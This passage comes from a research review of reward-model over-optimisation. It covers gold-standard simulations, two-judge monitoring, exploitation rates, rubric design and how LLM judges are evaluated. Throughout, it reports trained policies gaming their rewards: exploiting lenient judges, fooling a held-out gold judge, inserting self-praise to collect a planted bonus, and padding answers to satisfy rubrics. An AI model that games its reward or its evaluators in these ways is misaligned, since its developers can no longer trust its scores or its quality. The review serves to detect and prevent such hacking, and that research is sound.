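where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p = 1, increasing the data from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the second term's ceiling only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. The formula also suggests how far to optimise. Once K exceeds roughly log(pM), the data can't support any further gain, and more optimisation only adds risk.

The experiments rule out growth as fast as √M. For the smallest proxy, the √(log M) formula explained 99.2% of the variation in peak scores, compared with 80.3% for a curve proportional to √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The formula is harder to distinguish from a curve in log M, which explained 99.0%, although statistical tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies.

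Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels by drawing each one at random using the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The share of variation explained fell to about 95–96%, below the 97–99% in the paper's abstract, and log M fitted very slightly better for the smallest proxy.

The new formula complements the 2022 laws by describing how high the peak is for a given amount of data, while the older laws describe the rise and fall around it. The 2026 theory can explain why gains stop but not why quality falls, because its lower bound assumes an ideal proxy that makes the best possible estimate from the labels. Such a proxy is right on average about the answers it selects, so optimising against it further never lowers expected quality. The decline happens because real reward models fall short of this ideal.

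Aouad and colleagues also did not train a policy in these experiments. They selected or reweighted answers that the starting model had already written. Reinforcement learning can move a policy towards answers that the starting model would almost never write, and a reward model's errors may be much larger on those answers.

### When the gold standard resembles the proxy

None of these simulations can detect a mistake that the gold model shares with the proxy. Shared mistakes are a real possibility in the 2022 experiment, where both were GPT-3 models with an added output for the score. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to human feedback.

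In a story-writing experiment by Raychev and colleagues, the gold judge was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs of human-written stories. The proxies were smaller Qwen3 models trained on the gold judge's labels. On a fixed set of stories, proxies that reasoned before choosing matched the gold judge more often than proxies that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight comparisons, the policy with the highest gold rating was trained with a verdict-only proxy.

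The gold judge also gave only a verdict, so it may have favoured policies trained by judges like itself. The researchers checked 80 pairs of stories with a different, larger Qwen3 judge. It preferred the story from the policy trained by a verdict-only judge in 42 pairs (52.5%, 95% interval 42% to 63%). Eighty pairs are too few to settle the question, and the second judge was from the same model family as the first.

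The gold ratings also didn't reflect an obvious flaw. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of a policy had the same opening line. A judge that sees only two stories for one prompt can't detect this repetition, but a person who read ten of the policy's stories would notice it. In another 2026 experiment, policies learned to fool a gold judge that wasn't used in their training reward.

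A more capable gold model may make fewer mistakes. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes switching from an 8-billion-parameter gold model to GPT-4.1 Nano when the policies and proxies grew to about 3 billion parameters, because the gold standard had to be stronger than the proxy. But developers of the most capable models may have no stronger model to use.

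### Which results hold up?

Even if the gold model is a poor measure of quality, a fall in gold scores while proxy scores rise shows that the proxy has failed to reproduce its own training labels. Stiennon and colleagues and Dubois and colleagues both saw the same decline with human labels and human judges, so it isn't an artefact of simulation.

The benefits of larger proxies and more data are also fairly well supported. Coste and colleagues found the same trends using a different family of models and a gold model with 7 billion parameters. Aouad and colleagues confirmed the benefit of more data using a gold model ten times that size. Raychev and colleagues found that larger verdict-only proxies kept improving the gold ratings of a policy with 4 billion parameters, even when the proxy had 14 billion.

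There is some support from human ratings for the shape of the best-of-n law, but only near its start. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, showed mathematically that for a small amount of optimisation, the gain is approximately αd − βd², the same form as in 2022. They also derived the initial slope:

α = √2 × (correlation between proxy and quality) × (standard deviation of quality)

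For a correlation of 0.5 and a KL divergence of 0.1 nats, the first term predicts a gain of about 0.22 standard deviations. Choi and colleagues estimated both coefficients from human ratings of summaries, translations and stories, and predicted the gains on other items better than with the first term alone. But they tested the formula only up to 0.1 nats. Choosing the better of two answers gives 0.19 nats by the usual formula for KL divergence, so their data can't confirm where quality peaks or how far it then falls.

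The values of α and β, and therefore the location of the peak, are the results least likely to carry over to human feedback. Even within AlpacaFarm, Dubois and colleagues settled on a KL penalty ten times larger for training with human labels (0.02) than for training with simulated ones (0.002), partly because the two reward models used different scales.

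## What does a stronger judge kept out of training reveal?

In a simulation, the gold model defines quality. Developers training a real policy don't have one, but they can often afford a stronger judge than the one they train against if they use it sparingly. A cheap LLM judge grades every answer during training, while the stronger judge grades only a sample of answers from saved versions of the policy, called checkpoints. It is a sign of over-optimisation if the cheap judge's scores keep rising after the stronger judge's stall or fall.

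### The two-judge protocol

In *Rubric Dropout*, the training judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and the held-out judge was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs at least 20 times as much per token. Every 20 training steps, both judges graded the same answers against the same rubrics. The test prompts and their rubrics were not used in training. The medical test set was 1,000 hard prompts from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, and the science test set was 368 research questions from the ResearchQA benchmark.

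The proxy–gold gap is the difference between the two scores. In the medical run, it grew from 29 to 44 percentage points as the held-out score peaked and then declined. In the science run, the held-out score fell about 22 points from its peak.

The researchers also compared the judges criterion by criterion. The overclaim fraction is the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met and the held-out judge marks as unmet. Underclaim is the reverse. At step 600 of the medical run, the training judge passed 87.7% of the criteria and the held-out judge passed 48.7%. Overclaim was 41.5% and underclaim was 2.5%, so the training judge was the more lenient one in nearly all disagreements. The gap between the pass rates gives only the net difference, which would be zero if overclaim and underclaim were both 20%.

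The held-out judge could also distinguish policies that the training judge scored nearly the same. In some runs, the researchers left a random half of each rubric out of the reward at every step, so that a trick for satisfying one criterion would raise the reward less reliably. On science questions, the training judge passed 89.5% of criteria for the ordinary policy and 88.3% for the policy trained with partial rubrics, while the held-out judge passed 46.0% and 53.4%, respectively.

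The held-out judge usually comes from another developer, so that it is less likely to share the training judge's mistakes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical rubrics, using a judge from ByteDance's Doubao family, then graded it on physicians' criteria kept out of training. On the same answers, a second Doubao judge recorded a fall of 8.2 points, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 28.1 points, and GPT-5.6-luna about 19. The judges may also differ in ability, so shared family may not explain the whole difference.

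### Reading the trend instead of the gap

*Rubric Dropout* never interprets the size of the gap, because two judges can differ in strictness. If the held-out judge scored every output 10 points lower, the gap would be 10 points even for a policy that had exploited nothing. But a constant difference can't make one score fall while the other rises.

*SeekJudge* (2026) reports a large but fairly harmless gap between two measures. It compares reward models for agents that operate a computer, and uses a rule-based check of the finished task as the second measure. The pass rate given by one reward model, OS-Themis, started 16.9 points below the rule-based rate and ended 13.9 points below, because the two rose by similar amounts, about 8 and 5 points respectively. With another reward model, CUAJudge, the reward model's pass rate rose by 30.1 points and the rule-based rate by only 5.1.

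This reasoning holds only if the judge's bias is constant. Suppose the held-out judge marks down bulleted lists, and the policy gradually uses more of them. The held-out score would then fall even if the answers were no worse. *Rubric Dropout* acknowledges that the curves can't rule this out, and also examines the answers. Late in training, the ordinary policy's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer hit the length limit, so the lower held-out scores were justified in this case.

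In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) removed some of the uncertainty by planting a known bias. They added 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer had a chosen feature, such as certain words or praise for itself, and used the score without the bonus as the second measure. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to exploit the feature, and the proxy reward kept climbing while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. In the other two, no exploitation appeared before training ended.

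On an instruction-following task, the policy began to exploit the favoured words around step 116 but didn't exploit self-praise until around step 478. Early in training, answers with the favoured words were slightly more likely than others to be good, while self-praise was more common in poor answers. Ordinary training may therefore have encouraged the words before the policy learned to use them for the bonus. A judge that shows no divergence after 100 steps may still have a weakness that the policy hasn't found.

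A general benchmark can miss the damage too. After the policy learned to praise itself, its score on an instruction-following benchmark fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its score on Arena-Hard, where an LLM judge compares pairs of answers, barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard's judge may also favor self-praise.

### The exploitation rate

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* looks only at criteria that the policy has just started to get credit for, because a gap between average scores doesn't show how much of the policy's latest progress is real.

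The researchers trained four policies from the same 7-billion-parameter model, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each subject, one policy had a weak training judge, GPT-4o mini, and the other had a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded answers to 300 test prompts per subject at checkpoints 25 steps apart. The panel used the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training judges.

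A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at one checkpoint but did not at the previous one. The credit counts as incorrect only if all three panel members mark the criterion as unmet. Then

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

Here is an invented example with four criteria.

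| Weight | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Panel members who accept | Newly credited? | Incorrect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Unmet | Met | 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Unmet | Met | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Unmet | Met | 1 | Yes | No |
| 2 | Met | Met | 0 | No | – |

The newly credited criteria have a total weight of 10, and the panel unanimously rejects one with a weight of 4, so the exploitation rate is 40%. Under majority voting it would be 50%, because two of the three members also reject the criterion with a weight of 1. The last criterion doesn't count, since the policy already had credit for it.

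The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds because one accepting vote is enough to clear a credit. The bound can fail if all three members wrongly reject the same criterion, which is possible because models can share errors.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

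Training against the weak judge raised the panel's score for the medical policy from 25% to about 38% by step 250, but the score then slipped to 36% by step 450. The weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end of the run, so it gave no reason to stop training.

The researchers tested the panel by comparing its verdicts with those of medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. They used macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that weights recognising passes and recognising fails equally. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, and the strong training judge scored about 80. The expert labels therefore don't show that the panel is more accurate than the strong judge, and some of the credits the panel rejected may have been correct. Panel errors are less likely to explain the steep rise under the weak judge, because the same panel found no such rise under the strong one.

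### The HealthBench check

The researchers also had a different judge, GPT-4.1, grade the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench prompts, using physicians' rubrics that the policies had not trained on.

| Training step | Weak training judge | Strong training judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| 100 | 25.5% | 26.6% |
| 200 | 29.3% | 30.3% |
| 350 | 28.5% | 31.9% |
| 450 | 27.7% | 31.6% |

The policy with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and then lost 19% of its gain, calculated from the paper's scores (the text gives a quarter). The policy with the strong judge peaked later and higher, then stayed almost level. The weak-judge policy's decline is only 1.5 points in a single training run, which would be weak evidence alone. It is more convincing because the panel's score also fell late in that run.

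### How training judges gave undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 incorrect credits. The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain each one in a sentence, then sorted the explanations into three groups of similar size.

In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. In 35%, the answer left out the required point, or a required reason or qualification, and the judge filled it in. In the remaining 29%, the judge accepted a related idea, or just the right general topic, in place of the specific claim.

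One rubric item, for example, requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass during pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood. A lenient judge might pass an answer that gives only the first of these facts, mentions anaemia in pregnancy without explaining the mechanism, or says only that pregnancy changes the blood.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the share of each kind hardly differed between the judges, between subjects or over the course of training. The categories may partly reflect how GPT-5.4, a member of the panel, tends to explain disagreements.

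### Grading with and without the rubric

When both judges use the same rubric, comparing them can reveal that the training judge misapplied it, but not that the rubric itself describes a good answer poorly.

The researchers tested for this by having the three panel members compare the starting model's answers on 500 prompts with those of the medical policy trained under the strong judge. The panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

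In rubric-free grading, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The ratings below are averages over the three judges.

| Quality | Starting model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training improved only completeness. All three judges independently reported lower factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality.

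The strong training judge reduced the harm. By GPT-5.4's ratings, the overall decline in medicine was 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31.

But the instructions for rubric-free grading made this result more likely. Judges had to count false claims and place a long answer with several errors below a shorter accurate one. They also rated five qualities, including conciseness and relevance, before giving an overall score. These standards are sensible for medical advice, but the researchers chose them, and a different prompt might have produced a smaller reversal.

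The reversal was also much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. On 33% of the HealthBench prompts where both forms of grading produced a winner, the trained policy won under the rubric but lost to the starting model under rubric-free grading. The equivalent figure for the researchers' own prompts was 70%.

### Missing criteria

The researchers attribute this to rubrics that mostly reward answers for including things. They classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight was on items that require content, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. Only 8.6% was on items about accuracy or about things to leave out. During training, the share of content items that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of accuracy and restraint items it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

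Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. When a rubric lacks criteria for these faults, adding another paragraph can earn credit and rarely loses any. The average answer grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. As answers to the same prompt met more of the content items, they also made more claims and more false claims, but the proportion of false claims hardly changed, so the added errors seem to come mainly from saying more. Accuracy and restraint carry 22.5% of the weight in HealthBench's rubrics, which may be why the reversal was weaker there.

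This evidence is only correlational because the researchers didn't train a policy on rubrics with the missing criteria added. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes a similar experiment, but its researchers attribute most of the problem to adding up the points.

Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for telling a parent to take a baby to hospital and 2 points for each of ten minor pieces of advice. An answer with the hospital advice and five minor items scores 20 out of 30. So does an answer with all ten minor items and no mention of hospital. Now suppose the hospital advice and the first answer's five minor items are in one group, the other five are in another, and a group earns points only if the answer meets every item in it. The first answer still scores 20, but the second scores only 10.

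The researchers trained policies with various rewards. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the policies' answers for appropriateness, using physicians' criteria such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

| Training reward | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 54.1 |
| Sum of all criteria | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 |
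| Sum, with one criterion for appropriateness added | 34.2 |
| Rewritten groups, with the same criterion added | 43.1 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss, so missing criteria can't be the whole explanation. But adding a single criterion, which required the answer to stay in scope and suit the person asking, recovered almost as much. A version that combined both changes, and also rewrote each group and added a condition for failing it, recovered more than either change alone, but more than a third of the loss remained.

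Length alone explains little about how appropriate the answers were. The policy with half the length limit wrote answers that were 42% shorter but hardly more appropriate. The policy trained on the plain sum replied to "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

### When rubric-free judges disagree

The same researchers ran rubric-free comparisons in four subjects with judges from two developers. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each judge preferred the untrained policy, excluding ties and pairs where swapping the order of the answers changed the verdict.

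| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

Both judges rated medical answers worse and writing better after rubric training, but they reached opposite conclusions about science. The trained policy's science answers were more complete but less focused. Apparently DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged the extra material worth the length and GPT-5.6-luna did not. More accurate judges wouldn't necessarily settle this, because it depends on what the developers want from an answer. If the researchers had used only one of these judges, they could have reported that training clearly succeeded or clearly failed in science, depending on which judge they used.

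In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), the gains from rubric training also held up when two judges from different model families rated answers from 1 to 10 without access to the training rubric. The judges had a reference answer to compare against, which makes errors easier to notice. One of them was a Mistral model with only 7 billion parameters, so it was independent of the training judge but not especially strong.

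### The self-internalisation gap

A panel of three frontier models is expensive to run at every checkpoint. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a diagnostic that uses only the policy's own probabilities. It compares how the policy answers with and without access to the rubric.

At each checkpoint, the researchers put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how likely the same policy was to write each of those answers with the rubric and without it. The self-internalisation gap is

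gap = average of [log p(answer without the rubric) − log p(answer with the rubric)]

where each log-probability is an average per token. If the policy gives a typical token a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is log 0.40 − log 0.50, or about −0.22. If training raises the second probability to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11. Apart from sampling error, the gap is never above zero. With the sign reversed, it estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's answers with and without the rubric.

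The method works only if the answers written with the rubric are good by the panel's standard, and they were. Even before training, the medical model met 75% of the rubric by weight when it could see the criteria, while the policy trained under the weak judge never got above about 38% without seeing them. The score with the rubric also stayed high throughout training, so any narrowing of the gap wasn't caused by those answers getting worse.

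Across the four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Two curves that both rise and then level off tend to correlate highly, so comparing where they peak is a better test. In every run, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With both weak judges, the gap then stalled or widened again, while the training judge's score peaked at or near the final checkpoint.

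Longer answers don't seem to explain the pattern. Answers grew more under the weak judges than under the strong ones, yet the gap stopped closing only under the weak ones.

The benefit from stopping at the right time was modest. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, checkpoints chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13% below the best checkpoint on the panel's score, while those chosen by the training judge's score were 0.45% to 1.81% below it.

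The gap also can't detect missing criteria, because its target is an answer written to satisfy the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the final checkpoint, even though rubric-free judges preferred the starting model's answers.

*Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (2026) uses much the same comparison for training. The starting model acts as a teacher that sees the rubric, and the policy learns to give similar answers without seeing it. On medical and science questions, the resulting policy satisfied rubrics about as well as one trained with a judge. But this method trains the policy to close the gap directly, so a smaller gap would no longer be independent evidence that its answers had improved.

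## Does agreement with human labels make a judge reliable?

Developers usually choose a judge by testing it on a fixed set of human-labelled answers. If its verdicts match the labels often enough, they use it to grade new answers or to train a policy. The test takes little work, but a judge can do well on some measures of agreement and still be of little use for improving a policy.

### Agreement beyond chance

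The simplest measure of agreement is accuracy, the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches the human label. Accuracy can be high even when the judge misses most bad answers. Suppose people accept 95 of 100 answers and reject five. If the judge accepts 91 of the 95 and rejects one of the five, its accuracy is 92%, but it has missed four of the five bad answers.

Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by chance:

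κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the example, p_e is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so κ is only 0.16.

In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models labelled the same answers, and in one category all three marked nearly everything "False". Their percentage agreement was high, but κ was low because they disagreed about which few answers deserved a "True". Across all categories κ averaged 0.118, while researchers often ask for at least 0.60 from human raters.

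*Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges on MT-Bench, where each comparison is labeled A, B or tie. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 84.9% of the labels, but its κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.51. The paper attributes such gaps to a balanced mix of labels, which can't be right, because balance lowers chance agreement. If the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be a third and κ would be 0.77. A κ of 0.51 implies chance agreement of about 69%, which is possible only if one label was much more common than the others.

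Kappa can also be too high for a lenient judge. *Judging the Judges* (2024) points out that kappa adjusts for differences in how often the raters use each label, although evaluators want to detect those differences. Scott's pi avoids this by calculating p_e from the two raters' pooled labels. If people accept 50 of 100 answers, and the judge accepts those 50 and 40 of the others, they agree 60% of the time. Kappa is then 0.20, while pi is 0.05.

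None of these measures accounts for how serious an error is. Misranking two nearly identical answers lowers a judge's score as much as preferring a dangerous answer to an excellent one.

### Ranking models and ranking answers

For judges that give scores, researchers often report a correlation with the labels, which ranges from −1 to 1. Pearson's r measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Spearman's correlation does the same for ranks. Kendall's tau is the share of pairs that the judge and the labels put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders.

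A judge that often disagrees with people about single answers can still rank models much as they do. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena users, who compared answers from 20 models. A judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same answer as the user only 67% of the time, but the ranking of the 20 models based on its choices had a Spearman correlation of 0.97 with the users' ranking. Mistakes about single answers largely cancel out over many comparisons, unless they keep favouring the same model.

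Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, distinguishes system-level performance, or how well a judge compares models, from segment-level performance, or how well it compares single answers, and notes that a judge can be good at one and not the other. A system-level test suits a judge that will compare models on a leaderboard. A judge used for training needs a segment-level test, because training depends on differences between single answers.

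### Picking the best answer to one prompt

A judge's scores can even correlate well with quality over a whole set of answers while the judge still chooses badly for every prompt. Here is an invented example with three prompts and three answers to each.

| Prompt | True quality of answers A, B, C | Judge's scores for A, B, C | Judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9, 8, 7 | 7, 8, 9 | C, the worst |
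| Medium | 6, 5, 4 | 4, 5, 6 | C, the worst |
| Hard | 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | C, the worst |

The judge's scores have a Pearson and Spearman correlation of 0.8 with true quality. All of that correlation comes from the judge correctly scoring answers to easy prompts above answers to hard ones. Best-of-n compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those this judge always scores the worst one highest, so best-of-n would return it.

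*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) looked for this problem in real data, using 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. Three of the answers came from versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and one from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg used the dataset's own reference scores as given, so they are also only a proxy for quality.

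The main measure was recovery, the share of the possible improvement that the judge achieves:

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best answers − quality of random picks)

The overall correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, but it fell to 0.27 after Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets. Recovery was 21.0%, and GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random choice.

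Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. Based on these figures, differences between answers to the same prompt contributed only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47.

Ties were also a problem. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. Landesberg then showed it pairs of answers and asked which was better. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 60% to 4% and recovery rose from 21% to 61%. Where the separate scores had tied but the reference scores differed, GPT-5 chose correctly 78.5% of the time, so it could often detect differences that did not show up in its scores. But in a stricter test with four answers per prompt and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer separately.

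The choice of test answers can hide a judge's weakness. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful fifth answer to each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21% to 67%, even though the judge was no better at distinguishing the original four answers.

Landesberg also compared five judges on 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
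|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The five judges ranked in the same order by overall correlation as by recovery, and in nearly the same order by within-prompt correlation. So overall correlation, the usual measure, was a good guide to which judge was best here, though it gave little idea of how much any of them would help.

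Rescaling a judge's scores to match the labels more closely doesn't solve the problem. When Landesberg did this without reversing the order of any scores, the overall correlation rose by 23% on average, but recovery did not improve. Correcting for known error rates can likewise fix an average without helping the judge choose between two answers.

### Do benchmark scores predict training results?

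Unlike Landesberg, Frick and colleagues trained policies, in an early attempt to find out which test results predict the outcome of training. They took nine reward models that scored well on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark of answer pairs, and used each to train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and its policy learned to prefer the highest-scoring answer to another picked at random. Chatbot Arena users then cast 12,190 votes comparing the policies, without knowing which was which.

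Based on Elo ratings, which estimate relative strength from votes, the best policy would beat the original model about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies rated slightly below the original, although those differences were within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

A reward model's accuracy on single pairs of answers was the best predictor of a policy's rating. How well the reward model ranked the 20 Chatbot Arena models had almost no correlation with that rating. The researchers also predicted ratings better from a reward model's results on its weaker categories of prompt than from its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit weakness in any one area.

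RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the policies' ratings. Frick and colleagues had chosen only reward models that did well on RewardBench, and small differences among models with similar scores may be mostly noise. The correlation therefore doesn't mean that a poor RewardBench score is a good sign.

The correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the policies' ratings peaked at 0.80, when the researchers measured accuracy on the weaker categories. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.96, and choosing the best of many measures inflates the correlation. The researchers also trained the policies on a fixed set of answers from the original model, which made them less likely to exploit the reward models' errors than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

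In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used a simulated gold standard, which let them test more combinations. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each as the gold standard for the other nine, which served as proxies. For each of the 90 pairings, they compared the gain from optimising against the proxy with the gain from optimising directly against the gold model. The proxy's accuracy had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with the result of this comparison for best-of-n, and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Proxies with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies.

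If errors were just independent, normally distributed noise, accuracy would be enough to predict how much of a higher score is real. Wen, Lou and colleagues calculated the relationship numerically, but it also has a simple form:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√s) / π

where s is the fraction of an increase in the proxy score that reflects true quality. A judge with 75% accuracy would have an s of 0.5, and one with 90% accuracy an s of about 0.9. Real reward models did not follow this curve closely. With one gold model, quality hardly fell as optimisation increased. With another, it fell for nearly every proxy, including some with similar accuracy to those in the first case.

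Newer benchmarks are designed to be harder and more relevant. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25% instead of the 50% it would score with two answers. One part tests ties, where several answers are equally correct. For example, "red" and "green" are both correct answers to "Name a colour of the rainbow", so a reward model should score both well above any wrong answer without strongly preferring either.

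Scores on this benchmark correlated strongly with best-of-n results but were less predictive of results in reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model could do much worse in training if it was built from a different line of models than the policy, so the benchmark's top scorer may be the wrong choice for a particular policy.

For some tasks, benchmark rankings of reward models are still poor predictors of the models' results in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.26 with the models' best-of-n results and 0.37 with their reinforcement learning results. The two older benchmarks in the comparison had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14.

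### Using over-optimisation to assess the tests

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, asked which kinds of test best predict over-optimisation. They used maths problems, where correctness is easy to check. For each of 14 reward models, they increased n in best-of-n and plotted the proxy reward and a measure of true quality against the square root of the KL divergence. They summarised the difference in one number:

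γ = area between the two curves / area under the true-quality curve

A γ near zero means the proxy reward closely follows true quality. γ predicted the results of reinforcement learning fairly well, accounting for more than 70% of the variation in them (r² above 0.7). But calculating γ for one reward model took more than 500,000 model runs.

The researchers therefore tried 16 tests that need less compute, each with a different selection of correct and wrong answers. The table shows how well five of them predicted γ for a policy specialised in maths and for a general one, where true quality is whether the final answers are correct.

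| Correct answers in the test | Wrong answers in the test | r², maths policy | r², general policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from a GPT-4 model without RLHF | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | 0.94 | 0.80 |
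| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The first test, which RewardBench uses for maths, predicted almost nothing. Its human-written solutions averaged 219 tokens, while GPT-4o's rewrites of them averaged 407, and the wrong answers also tended to be long, so a reward model could pass by recognising the style of the human solutions without checking the maths. Tests worked better when the correct and wrong answers looked alike and the wrong ones came from many models, probably because each model makes different mistakes.

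These results are somewhat inflated because the tests and γ are based on the same 500 problems. Wen, Lou and colleagues found that accuracy predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well as they rewrote more of the test prompts.

Kim and colleagues also warn against choosing a test only because it predicts γ. For the results of reinforcement learning, one test with an r² of nearly 0.9 for γ had an r² of 0.74, while another test reached 0.83. Since γ comes from best-of-n, a test chosen to predict it can fit that method too closely.

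### Can a less accurate judge train a better policy?

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, measured the accuracy of judges separately from the results of training on their rewards. The judges marked answers to medical and science questions against rubrics, either with "true" or "false" for each criterion or with a rating from 0 to 10. Two small policies were trained on each kind of reward, and a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the results. The researchers measured accuracy by comparing the training judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models.

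With GPT-OSS-20B as the training judge, ratings were less accurate than true-or-false verdicts in all four settings but produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons, probably because the ratings resulted in fewer ties. The training algorithm samples eight answers to a prompt and rewards each one according to how it compares with the rest. If six answers have the same score, 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and if all eight do, the prompt provides no training signal.

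The evidence for ratings is not very strong. With a smaller training judge, ratings won only three of eight comparisons, and their total of 10 out of 16 could easily be due to chance. Many of the differences were also small compared with the variation between repeated runs.

Accuracy and training results moved together in much of the study, so the ratings result doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant. Asking a judge to check all the criteria at once reduced its accuracy in seven of eight settings and led to worse policies in 10 of 16 comparisons. Judges that gave the verdict before explaining it were the most accurate in five of eight settings and trained the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons.

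### Why a few errors can matter more than the average

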